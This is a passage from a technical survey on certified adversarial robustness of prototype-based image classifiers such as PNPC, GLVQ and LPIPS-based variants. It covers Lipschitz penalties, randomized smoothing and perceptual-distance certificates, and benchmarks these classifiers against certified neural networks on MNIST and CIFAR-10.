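Learning the prototypes seems to help more than learning the metric. PNPC, which keeps the plain distance and learns the prototypes, had an exact robust accuracy of 75.5% at radius 1.5, compared with 54.5% for ARML. Some of this gap comes from differences in evaluation, but Voráček and Hein's value for ordinary 1-NN was only about four points higher than the one in the table.

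*Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) proposes a training objective that enlarges the sphere within which a training example can move without its nearest neighbour under the learned metric changing class. One can add this objective to any metric-learning method that trains on triplets, each consisting of an example, a neighbour of the same class and a neighbour of a different class.

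### Deep embeddings with a penalty on stretching

Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, point out that multiplying the input by $Q$ in a matrix metric is the same operation as a fully connected layer without a bias or an activation function. Adding a nonlinear activation, or more layers, turns GMLVQ into a deep prototype classifier whose network and prototypes can be trained together.

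With this flexibility, the exact formula no longer applies. The boundary between two prototypes is still flat in the embedding, but the set of inputs that the network maps onto it can have almost any shape, so finding the distance from an input to that set is as hard as verifying the network. A distance-based decision on top of ordinary network features doesn't guarantee much robustness either. On MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner used ℓ2 changes averaging 1.26 to 1.75 to fool three designs that apply k-NN to such features. Fooling an adversarially trained network without k-NN took changes averaging 2.83.

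Khan and colleagues try to make the composition rule useful by training the network to stretch as little as possible. For every training image $x_i$ they create a noisy copy $y_i$ by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel. The penalty is

$$\sum_i \max\left\{0,\ \|\varphi(x_i) - \varphi(y_i)\|_2^2 - L^2\,\|x_i - y_i\|_2^2\right\},$$

where $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant they would like the network to have. They add it, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual classification loss.

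On MNIST they set σ = 0.1 and $L$ = 0.032. A noisy copy of a 784-pixel image is then typically at ℓ2 distance 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original. The embedding may move by 0.032 × 2.8 ≈ 0.09 without penalty, while a move of 0.14 gives a penalty of about 0.012. Each image requires only one extra run of the network, whereas adversarial training searches for a damaging change at every step.

The experiment tests three heads on each of two embedding networks, one trained with the penalty and one without it. A head is the final part of the classifier, which turns an embedding into a label. The three heads were a linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by a wide margin, and GLVQ with one prototype per class. Khan and colleagues first trained each network with the linear head, then froze the network and fitted the other two heads to the same features. They stored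 the GLVQ prototypes as images and passed them through the network, so a person can still look at them.

The table shows averages over five rounds of cross-validation on the training data. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the mean size of the changes the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack needed on MNIST.

| Head | Penalty | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Imagenette accuracy | C&W on MNIST, mean ℓ2 |
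|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.2% | 0.91 |
| Linear | yes | 98.4% | 76.3% | 65.2% | 1.79 |
| SVM | no | 98.3% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 0.91 |
| SVM | yes | 98.5% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 1.79 |
| GLVQ | no | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 1.57 |
| GLVQ | yes | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% | 2.93 |

On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubles the size of the changes needed to alter a prediction, without reducing accuracy. Under projected gradient descent (PGD) with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty keeps about 53% accuracy, while every model without it falls almost to zero. The same model keeps about 81% under a weaker, single-step gradient attack. Khan and colleagues restarted PGD only once per image and did not run AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy may well be lower than 53%.

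The results on photographs are weaker. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowers the GLVQ model's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and leaves the mean change needed by the C&W attack at 0.194. On Imagenette, it raises the mean change from 0.387 to 0.414, an increase of less than one standard deviation, and lowers accuracy by nine points. Under PGD on Imagenette, the SVM head with the penalty does better than GLVQ over most of the relevant range.

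Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of head matters more than the penalty. They attribute GLVQ's advantage to its margin, but the SVM head also maximises a margin and does no better than the linear head on MNIST under C&W. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain this. Part of the advantage could come from the attacks, since PGD used the GLVQ loss for GLVQ models and the cross-entropy loss for the others. The choice of loss can have a large effect. In preliminary runs, they mistakenly included the stretching penalty in the attack's loss, which made the models look much more robust than they were.

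Whether a deep embedding is worth having depends on the data. On MNIST, GLVQ with ℓ∞ distances on raw pixels has an accuracy of 96.3% and a proven robust accuracy of 80.8% at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. The deep model's accuracy is less than two points higher, but its robust accuracy is lower by much more than that, even though it is measured at a smaller radius and is not proven. On CIFAR-10, however, the embedding raises accuracy from less than 50% for GLVQ on raw pixels to more than 75%.

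### Why the penalty gives no certificate

Khan and colleagues call their robustness empirical because the network does not satisfy the constraint. For pairs of clean and noisy inputs, they measured how often the embedding moved by more than $L$ times the size of the noise, and the average ratio of movement to noise size.

| Data | Weight λ | Pairs that violate the constraint | Mean stretch (target at most 0.032) | Accuracy |
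|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

The main experiments used λ = 10, for which the constraint fails on 25% of sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. A larger weight reduces the violations but severely lowers accuracy on photographs.

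Even with no violations, random samples could not prove a Lipschitz bound, because they are unlikely to hit the directions an attacker looks for. For example, a map that returns the brightness of one of the 784 pixels has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because changing that pixel alone changes the output by the same amount. Random noise affects all the pixels, so only a small part of it falls on this one. The map's average stretch under such noise is 0.028, the same as for the MNIST embedding. Dividing a margin by 0.032 for this map would overstate the certified radius by a factor of 31.

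The training curves also suggest that 0.032 is not a meaningful bound, because they are almost the same for $L$ = 0, which penalises every movement of the embedding. The penalty therefore acts more like a general constraint that discourages the embedding from moving under noise, while the classification loss prevents the embedding from collapsing to a single point.

### Embeddings with a proven bound

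A certificate requires a proven upper bound on the embedding's Lipschitz constant, preferably one that holds by construction. If one map stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, together they stretch them by at most $L_1L_2$, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound for the whole network. Under ℓ2, a linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its matrix, and a ReLU activation's constant is 1.

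According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, every feed-forward network of standard layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, with attention layers as the exception. But the layer-by-layer bound for an ordinary network is usually too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 2 have a combined bound of 1,024, even though there may be no direction that all ten stretch by the full factor of 2. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers. The practical solution is to restrict each layer's constant to at most 1 during training, so the whole network cannot stretch distances at all.

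Any certified radius in the embedding is then a certified radius for the input. Sitawarin and Wagner's *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) proposes applying 1-NN to the features of an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input) with an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. The hypothesis margin gives the certificate, though the pairwise bound or the exact radius could be used instead. Either would still give only a lower bound on the radius for the input, because an attacker may be unable to move the embedding in the most damaging direction.

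Random noise offers another way to bound the stretching. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) extends randomized smoothing to prototype classifiers. In few-shot learning, a classifier must recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. A common method uses the mean embedding of each class's examples as its prototype, so the network needs no retraining.

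The smoothed embedding of an input is the average embedding over many noisy copies of it. If every embedding has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the average changes slowly however erratic the network is. To see why, write $g(x)$ for the average of $\varphi(x+\eta)$ over the noise η. For any two directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1, the rate at which $\langle u, g(x)\rangle$ changes as $x$ moves along $v$ is

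$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle u, \varphi(x+\eta)\rangle\,\langle v,\eta\rangle\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|\langle v, \eta\rangle| \;=\; \frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \;\approx\; \frac{0.8}{\sigma}.$$

The smoothed embedding therefore has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most $0.8/\sigma$, and the composition rule applies without any restriction on the network's layers.

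The guarantee is probabilistic because a program can only estimate the average over all possible noise from a finite number of noisy copies, and it has to allow for error in that estimate. The certified radius is also limited to about 1.25σ, because prototypes that are averages of embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, which makes the margin at most 1. With σ = 0.5, the composition rule cannot certify an ℓ2 radius above 0.63, however well the network separates the classes. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

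## Prototypes under a perceptual image distance

A certified radius in an embedding needs no conversion to pixels if the size of the attacker's change is measured in the same embedding. Voráček and Hein measure both in an embedding whose distances are meant to match how different two images look to people.

### How LPIPS compares two images

The distance, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), compares the activations that two images produce inside a fixed network, here AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier. Each layer outputs a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position. A channel responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour.

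1. Run the image through the network and record the activations after several layers. For AlexNet these are usually the outputs of the first five ReLU steps.
2. At each position, divide the list of channel values by its ℓ2 length, so that the list has length 1.
3. Divide all values in layer $l$ by $\sqrt{H_l W_l}$, where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of its grid. Layers with large grids then count no more than layers with small ones.
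4. Join the results into one long vector, $\varphi(x)$.

The LPIPS distance between images $x$ and $y$ is $\|\varphi(x) - \varphi(y)\|_2$. Voráček and Hein leave out the original version's channel weights, which are learned from human judgements. ReLU outputs are never negative, and two non-negative vectors of norm 1 are at most $\sqrt2$ apart, so each of the five layers adds at most 2 to the squared distance. The largest possible LPIPS distance is therefore $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

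Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) make the case for using LPIPS against attackers in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They showed people an original photograph and an attacked copy for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers across seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of "different" answers for an attack correlated with its mean LPIPS distance under AlexNet (r = 0.94). Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched the answers better than the ℓ2 distance between pixels did.

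### Certifying on the sphere

Voráček and Hein treat $\varphi(x)$ as the input and train ℓ2 prototypes on it with the PNPC objective. Any image within LPIPS distance $r$ of the original has features within ℓ2 distance $r$ of the original's features, so the ℓ2 pairwise bound is also a valid certificate for LPIPS distance. One drawback is that a learned prototype may be a point that no image maps to, in which case it can't be displayed as an image.

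The plain ℓ2 certificate allows the attacker too much, including feature vectors that AlexNet can't produce. After normalisation, the channel values at each position are non-negative and lie on a sphere. An example with one position and two channels shows how much difference these constraints make. Let the original image's features be $(1, 0)$, the right-class prototype $(1.4, 0.2)$ and the wrong-class prototype $(0, 0)$.

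| Points the attacker may use | Closest tied point | Distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plane | (0.72, −0.04) | 0.283 |
| The circle of radius 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.632 |
| The non-negative part of the circle | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.894 |

With thousands of positions, the constraints define a non-convex problem, and Voráček and Hein compute a lower bound on its solution from the dual. Here $z$ denotes the original image's features, $x$ the changed features and $N$ the number of layers. The parts of $z$ and $x$ at position $p$ are $z_p$ and $x_p$, and the sphere there has radius $r_p$. As before, $w_i$ is a right-class prototype and $w_j$ a wrong-class one. With $v = w_j - w_i$ and $b = \tfrac12(\|w_i\|^2 - \|w_j\|^2)$, the features $x$ are at least as close to $w_j$ as to $w_i$ exactly when $\langle v, x\rangle + b \ge 0$.

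1. Both $x$ and $z$ have squared length $N$, so $\|x - z\|^2 = 2N - 2\langle x, z\rangle$. The attacker therefore wants $\langle x, z\rangle$ to be as large as possible.
2. If the attack succeeds, $\langle v, x\rangle + b$ isn't negative. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, it follows that $\langle x, z\rangle \le \langle x, z + \lambda v\rangle + \lambda b$.
3. Since $x_p$ has no negative entries, the negative entries of $z_p + \lambda v_p$ can only lower the product. Replace them by zero and write the result as $(z_p + \lambda v_p)^+$. By Hölder's inequality, position $p$ contributes at most $r_p\,\|(z_p + \lambda v_p)^+\|_2$.

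Together these steps give

$$\|x - z\|_2 \;\ge\; \sqrt{\,2N - 2\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big[\lambda b + \sum_p r_p\,\big\|(z_p + \lambda v_p)^+\big\|_2\Big]}\,.$$

(The paper's proposition has the signs of both λ terms reversed, and as printed it returns zero for every correctly classified input.) Any λ gives a valid certificate. The expression in brackets is convex in λ, so bisection can find the best value by checking whether the expression is falling or rising at an interval's midpoint and keeping the half that contains the minimum. The bounds for individual pairs then combine into $\min_j \max_i$ as usual.

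In the example, the expression is $\lambda + \max(0,\, 1 - 1.4\lambda)$. It is smallest at $\lambda \approx 0.714$, and the certified distance is 0.756. This is well above the 0.283 of the plain ℓ2 certificate, but it is below 0.894 because the dual in effect also lets the attacker use points inside the circle.

A second and probably more important source of looseness is that most points satisfying both constraints still don't correspond to any image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the features of all possible images form a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions, folded inside a larger space. The closest tied point may be far from that surface. Restricting the attacker to the surface would make the certificate tighter, but Voráček and Hein consider the computation intractable. The pairwise bound also uses only one right-class prototype at a time, as it does for pixels. For all these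 reasons, the result is a lower bound on the exact LPIPS radius.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The perceptual PNPC classifies 80.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 49.2% for the PNPC that uses pixel ℓ2 distance. Its CRA is 40.5%, and its accuracy under the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) is 70.3%. This attack, from Laidlaw and colleagues, uses gradient descent to make the classifier fail while penalising any LPIPS distance above the limit. Voráček and Hein believe theirs is the first certificate for LPIPS. Their plot of certified accuracy for radii from 0 to 1 shows that the sphere and non-negativity constraints raise it considerably.

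They don't state the radius for the 40.5% and the 70.3%. It is presumably 0.5, because they compare these figures with the 9.8% accuracy that Laidlaw and colleagues measured at that radius for a ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained the ResNet-50 on adversarial examples within a limited LPIPS distance. The PNPC is more accurate than the ResNet-50 on unmodified images, where the ResNet-50 reaches 71.6%, and under attack, where even the PNPC's certified accuracy is four times the ResNet-50's accuracy.

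The comparison favours the PNPC, however, because it classifies images using the same distance that limits the attacker. A change of LPIPS size 0.5 moves the PNPC's features by exactly 0.5, but the ResNet-50 computes its own features, which the same change may move much further. The two papers may also have used different versions of AlexNet, and the changes allowed within a distance of 0.5 depend on the network. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on CIFAR-10, while Voráček and Hein don't specify the training data.

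The gap between 40.5% and 70.3% leaves the robustness of almost 30% of the test images unknown. With ℓ∞ prototypes on MNIST, this share was below 0.5%.

### Small pixel changes still fool the classifier

Voráček and Hein also attacked the perceptual PNPC with ordinary pixel changes. Its accuracy fell to 49% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. Under ℓ2 it fell to 51% at radius 0.14, 29% at 0.25, 5% at 0.5 and 0% at 1.

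People hardly notice the smaller of these changes. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, compared with 7% of pairs at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. The loss of all accuracy at 8/255 is therefore weaker evidence than the loss at 4/255. The study used ImageNet photographs, which are larger than CIFAR-10 images, and image size may affect how visible a change is.

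These failures are consistent with the certificate. If the radius is 0.5 and all figures refer to the same test images, at least 17.5% of the images have a valid certificate and still change their label after a pixel change of at most 2/255. Each of those pixel changes must then have an LPIPS size of at least 0.5, so AlexNet's features can change a lot while the image looks the same. The CIFAR-10 attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues used for testing had an average LPIPS size of 1.13, more than twice the presumed radius.

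The table compares the perceptual PNPC with three ResNet-50 networks from Laidlaw and colleagues. A spatial attack shifts parts of the image slightly, and a recolouring attack changes its colours. Every column after the first gives accuracy under attack.

| Model | Unmodified images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
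| ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained against LPIPS | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 9.8% |
| Perceptual PNPC | 80.3% | 0% | 0% | – | – | 70.3% |

The network trained against LPIPS changes resists four kinds of attack that were not used in its training, but it is weak against LPA. The PNPC resists LPA but is weak against the other four. Voráček and Hein therefore leave open whether robustness under LPIPS carries over to other threats. One plausible reason for the difference is that training changed the ResNet-50 itself, whereas PNPC training moves only the prototypes and leaves AlexNet as sensitive as before. The ResNet-50's training also allowed LPIPS changes of up to 1, which is closer to the size of the test attacks.

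### Is LPIPS the right distance for a certificate?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a perceptual threat model because no single pixel norm covers the changes that people overlook. In the table, the network trained against ℓ∞ keeps 49.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 4.8% under spatial ones. An ℓ∞ limit large enough to include spatial changes would also allow very conspicuous changes. LPIPS gives similar sizes to attacks that are about equally visible, so a single limit can cover many kinds. On 100 classes of ImageNet, their best network had 32.5% accuracy when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks of other kinds. Training against ℓ2 gave 12.3%, and training against ℓ∞ gave 0.5%.

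The objection is that the correlation of 0.94 compares averages over many images, while an attacker needs only one change that LPIPS misjudges. An invisible change may have a large LPIPS size and so fall outside the certificate, as happens with the perceptual PNPC. The certificate may also guarantee the old label after a visible change with a small LPIPS size, even if the image now shows something else.

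The human study contains some evidence of the second error, since changes made under the same LPIPS limit weren't equally visible. With LPIPS limited to 0.5, participants noticed 27% of the changes made by LPA but only 9% of those made by another gradient attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed for the same limit. The gap may partly reflect how much of the limit each attack used, and a noticeable change doesn't necessarily alter what the picture shows.

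Newer perceptual distances have the same weakness. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim, which compares images by the features of three large vision networks. They produced pairs of images that look identical but have DreamSim distances as large as those between pictures of different things. They also cite several earlier attacks on LPIPS and work showing that shifting an image by one pixel can disturb LPIPS.

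### Perceptual distances with proven bounds

Researchers first tried to repair LPIPS without proofs, for example by averaging over random transformations of the image or by training the network on adversarial examples. LipSim, the distance that Ghazanfari and colleagues propose, comes with a guarantee. It replaces DreamSim's networks with a single network $f$ that has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and it scales every output to length 1. The distance is

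$$d(x, y) = 1 - \langle f(x), f(y)\rangle .$$

Adding a change $\delta$ to $x$ changes this distance by $\langle f(x) - f(x+\delta),\, f(y)\rangle$. Since $f(y)$ has length 1 and $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, the distance changes by at most $\|\delta\|_2$. A tiny pixel change therefore can't make the distance between two similar images large.

Scaling to length 1 can break the Lipschitz bound, because it stretches vectors that are shorter than 1. LipSim therefore adds a constant vector to the output to make it longer, and abstains if the result is still too short. It never abstained on NIGHT, the dataset of human similarity judgements that Ghazanfari and colleagues used. They first trained the network to reproduce DreamSim's features on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on the judgements in NIGHT with a loss that enlarges the margin.

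Each example in NIGHT consists of a reference image and two variations, and the task is to choose the variation that people find more similar to the reference. This is a nearest-prototype decision with two prototypes. If $x_a$ is the variation closer to the reference $x$ and $x_b$ the other, the certified ℓ2 radius for changes to the reference is

$$\frac{d(x, x_b) - d(x, x_a)}{\|f(x_a) - f(x_b)\|_2} .$$

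For unit vectors, the squared ℓ2 distance is exactly $2d$, so LipSim's certificate is the ℓ2 pairwise bound combined with the composition rule for a Lipschitz constant of 1. LipSim divides by the distance between the variations' features, whereas a more general certificate for Lipschitz networks would divide by 2, the largest possible distance between two unit vectors. If the features are 0.5 apart and the numerator is 0.1, LipSim certifies a radius of 0.2 instead of 0.05. The same reasoning would extend to a classifier with many prototypes through $\min_j \max_i$.

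Randomized smoothing can also certify a perceptual distance. Center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein proposed in 2021, computes the outputs for many noisy copies of an image and returns the centre of a ball that contains at least half of those outputs. Ghazanfari and colleagues object that this takes many runs of the network per image. They add that the bound is very loose, because the proof needs the triangle inequality, which many perceptual distances satisfy only approximately. Unweighted LPIPS satisfies it exactly, since it is an ℓ2 distance between features.

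LipSim and the perceptual PNPC certify robustness to different kinds of change. The PNPC's certificate covers every change of small LPIPS size, however much the pixel values change, but it leaves out many small pixel changes. LipSim's certificate covers every pixel change up to a given ℓ2 size, including the invisible ones that defeat the PNPC. But it may not cover a one-pixel shift of a finely detailed photograph, because that can be a large ℓ2 change.

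## Accuracy against certified neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Neural networks usually classify images more accurately than prototype classifiers do, but their certificates tend to be looser. Whether accuracy or certificate tightness matters more depends on the dataset and the threat norm.

### MNIST in 2022

Voráček and Hein compared their prototypes with several kinds of certified network. GloRob bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and LocLip bounds it separately near each input. OrthConv uses layers that preserve lengths, so its Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1. BCP and CAP compute an outer bound on the set of outputs an attacker could cause. All five give deterministic guarantees. SmoothLip uses randomized smoothing, so its guarantees hold only with high probability, and an asterisk marks its results below.

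| MNIST, ℓ2 (2022) | CRA at 1.5 | CRA / URA at 1.58 | CRA at 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 75.5% | 73.0% / 73.0% | 56.1% | 97.3% |
| GLVQ | 69.7% | 67.1% / 67.1% | 53.5% | 95.8% |
| 1-NN | 52.1% | 47.3% / 47.3% | 23.7% | 96.9% |
| GloRob | – | 62.8% / 81.9% | – | 97.0% |
| OrthConv | – | 61.0% / 75.5% | – | 98.1% |
| LocLip | – | 55.8% / 78.2% | – | 96.3% |
| BCP | – | 47.9% / 64.7% | – | 92.4% |
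| CAP | – | 44.5% / 67.9% | – | 88.1% |
| SmoothLip, σ = 0.5 | 81.8%* | – | 0%* | 98.7% |
| SmoothLip, σ = 1 | 62.7%* | – | 44.9%* | 93.7% |

PNPC certifies 10.2 percentage points more than GloRob, the best deterministic network, and is slightly more accurate. GLVQ also beats all five deterministic networks, while 1-NN beats only CAP.

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, SmoothLip certifies more images than PNPC at radius 1.5 but none at radius 2, probably because of a sampling limit. Randomized smoothing certifies a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the right label and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, $p$ has to be estimated from a sample. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the right label, the sample shows with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius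 of 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. More noise raises this limit but makes the digits harder to classify. With σ = 1, SmoothLip has lower accuracy than PNPC and certifies fewer images at both radii.

Under ℓ∞ the order is reversed.

| MNIST, ℓ∞ (2022) | CRA / URA at 0.3 | CRA / URA at 0.4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC (ℓ∞) | 78.7% / 78.9% | 65.6% / 66.0% | 94.7% |
| GLVQ (ℓ∞) | 80.8% / 81.0% | 61.3% / 62.9% | 96.3% |
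| ℓ∞-distance network | 93.1% / 95.3% | – | 98.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 93.0% / 94.0% | 87.4% / 90.4% | 98.2% |
| ReLU-S | 80.7% / 92.1% | – | 97.3% |
| CAP | 56.9% / – | – | 87.4% |

CROWN-IBP bounds the range of values that each node can take under attack. ReLU-S trains the network so that few nodes can switch between their two modes, which speeds up exact verification. In the ℓ∞-distance network, each node computes the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned vector. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* that such nodes have a Lipschitz constant of 1. An ℓ∞ prototype classifier does the same calculation in a single layer. Since both classifiers rely on distances, the 14-point gap between them seems to come from the network's many stacked layers.

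### One classifier against three norms

A defence against changes bounded in one norm may fail against changes bounded in another. Croce and Hein trained a network, MMR-U, for certified robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes at once, and Voráček and Hein tested their prototypes at the radii chosen for it. An image counts as robust to the union of the three threats only if no change within any of the three radii alters its label.

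| MNIST, CRA / URA (2022) | Union | ℓ∞, 0.1 | ℓ2, 0.3 | ℓ1, 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC (ℓ2) | 85.8% / 85.8% | 85.8% / 85.8% | 95.6% / 95.6% | 96.2% / 96.2% | 97.3% |
| GLVQ (ℓ2) | 80.9% / 80.9% | 80.9% / 80.9% | 93.2% / 93.2% | 94.2% / 94.2% | 95.8% |
| 1-NN | 78.3% / – | 78.3% / – | 93.6% / 93.6% | 95.0% / – | 96.9% |
| MMR-U | 79.2% / 87.6% | 87.6% / 87.6% | 89.6% / 93.8% | 79.2% / 93.6% | 97.0% |

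PNPC achieves this for several norms without special training. For all three distance-based classifiers, the union equals the ℓ∞ value. The pairwise bound explains why. For each norm, it is the same number $c$ divided by the dual norm of the difference between two prototypes. Suppose two prototypes differ by $t$ in each of 100 pixels and agree elsewhere. The ℓ∞ bound is then $c/(100t)$, the ℓ2 bound is $c/(10t)$ and the ℓ1 bound is $c/t$. If the ℓ∞ bound is at least 0.1, the ℓ2 bound is at least 1 and the ℓ1 bound at least 10, well above the tested radii of 0.3 and 1. Prototypes of different digits usually differ in many pixels, so an image that withstands the ℓ∞ change withstands the other two.

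MMR-U certifies more images than PNPC under ℓ∞. Its ℓ1 certificate is weak, proving stability for 79.2% of the images although 93.6% survive the attack.

### Comparing an exact value with a lower bound

PNPC's 73.0% is the share of stable images, while GloRob's 62.8% is the share proved stable, and GloRob's true robust accuracy may be anywhere between 62.8% and 81.9%.

One classifier is definitely more robust than another on a test set if its CRA is higher than the other's URA. By this standard, PNPC is more robust than BCP and CAP at ℓ2 radius 1.58, but its ranking against GloRob, LocLip and OrthConv remains open. GloRob is ahead of PNPC if at least 54% of its undecided images are stable, and for OrthConv the required share is 83%. The attack on GloRob was weaker than the AutoAttack runs on OrthConv, so a stronger attack could lower GloRob's URA of 81.9%.

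The same test is conclusive in other comparisons. Under ℓ∞ attacks at radius 0.3, PNPC's accuracy falls to 78.9%, while CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy is 93.0%, so CROWN-IBP is more robust. PNPC is more robust than MMR-U at the tested ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii and less robust at the tested ℓ∞ radius. For the union of the three threat models, the test is again inconclusive, because PNPC's 85.8% lies between MMR-U's certified accuracy of 79.2% and its accuracy under attack of 87.6%.

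The abstract of the 2022 paper says PNPC has better ℓ2 "robustness guarantees" than neural networks, which is accurate as worded. For anyone who needs a proof of robustness for each image, the classifier with proofs for more images is the better choice, even if the network's predictions are also stable on some images without proofs.

Saralajew and colleagues point out that a fair comparison must also consider computing time. A Lipschitz network's certificate takes a single run, whereas PNPC's exact radii take about half a second per image. With its fast lower bound alone, PNPC still certifies 67% of the test set and leads GloRob by about 4 points. The exact computation adds another 6 points to that lead.

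It is harder to judge how well OrthConv was tuned. Voráček and Hein trained it on MNIST themselves, using a design made for CIFAR-10. They added two black pixels on each side of the digits to match the expected image size, and they concede that this is probably not the best way to adapt the design. However, they tried 20 combinations of two settings, measured CRA after every pass through the data and reported the highest value. The best result from each run ranged from 57.2% to 61.0%, so further changes to these two settings would be unlikely to close the 12-point gap to PNPC, though a different architecture might. Networks of the OrthConv type certify more images than GloRob on CIFAR-10 but fewer on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST version could be improved.

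### CIFAR-10 in 2022

On CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein's prototype classifiers do worse than every certified network in the ℓ2 comparison.

| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 36/255 (2022) | Accuracy | CRA | URA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 49.2% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| GLVQ | 48.6% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| 1-NN | 35.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 60.8% |
| GloRob | 77.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% |
| LocLip | 77.4% | 60.7% | 70.4% |
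| SmoothLip, σ = 0.25 | 77.1% | 67.9%* | – |

PNPC's lower CRA reflects its lower accuracy rather than weak certificates. PNPC is provably stable on 85% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 78% for LocLip. Even if it were stable on all of them, its CRA would be 49.2%, still below BCP's.

The difference is much smaller against three norms at once. With radii of 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, the CRA in the union is 35.4% for the MMR-U network, 35.2% for GLVQ, 32.7% for PNPC and 22.5% for 1-NN. MMR-U's clean accuracy is only 53.0%, so the network also lost accuracy in exchange for certified robustness in several norms.

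The paper reports two different sets of CIFAR-10 values at ℓ2 radius 0.1. Its ℓ2 results give 43.9% for PNPC, 43.3% for GLVQ and 31.2% for 1-NN, while its results for several norms give 41.9%, 41.5% and 29.7%. The second set exactly matches the values for radius 36/255, or 0.14. It looks like a copying error, because it would mean that hardly any image has an exact radius between 0.1 and 0.14. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions, because MMR-U certifies 46.4% at ℓ2 radius 0.1 and leads in either case, and the union values of the prototypes depend on ℓ∞.

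### Certified networks in 2025 and 2026

Networks have improved much on CIFAR-10 since then. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes one of the strongest designs. Most of its layers multiply by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is therefore 1, which avoids the loose bounds of ordinary networks.

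Convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, don't fit this scheme well. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution within one channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping the sign of its values. The proof assumes that values shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and leaves the rest in place, so that the next matrix can combine neighbours. Its nonlinear step takes the absolute value of some coordinates, which can't increase distances either.

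The next table uses the same ℓ2 radius as before, 36/255. LOT-20 and BRONet are length-preserving networks from 2022 and 2025, respectively. The last row shows a LipNeXt model whose training data also included images generated by a diffusion model.

| Classifier | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 CRA | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 25 million | 49.2% | 41.9% | – | – |
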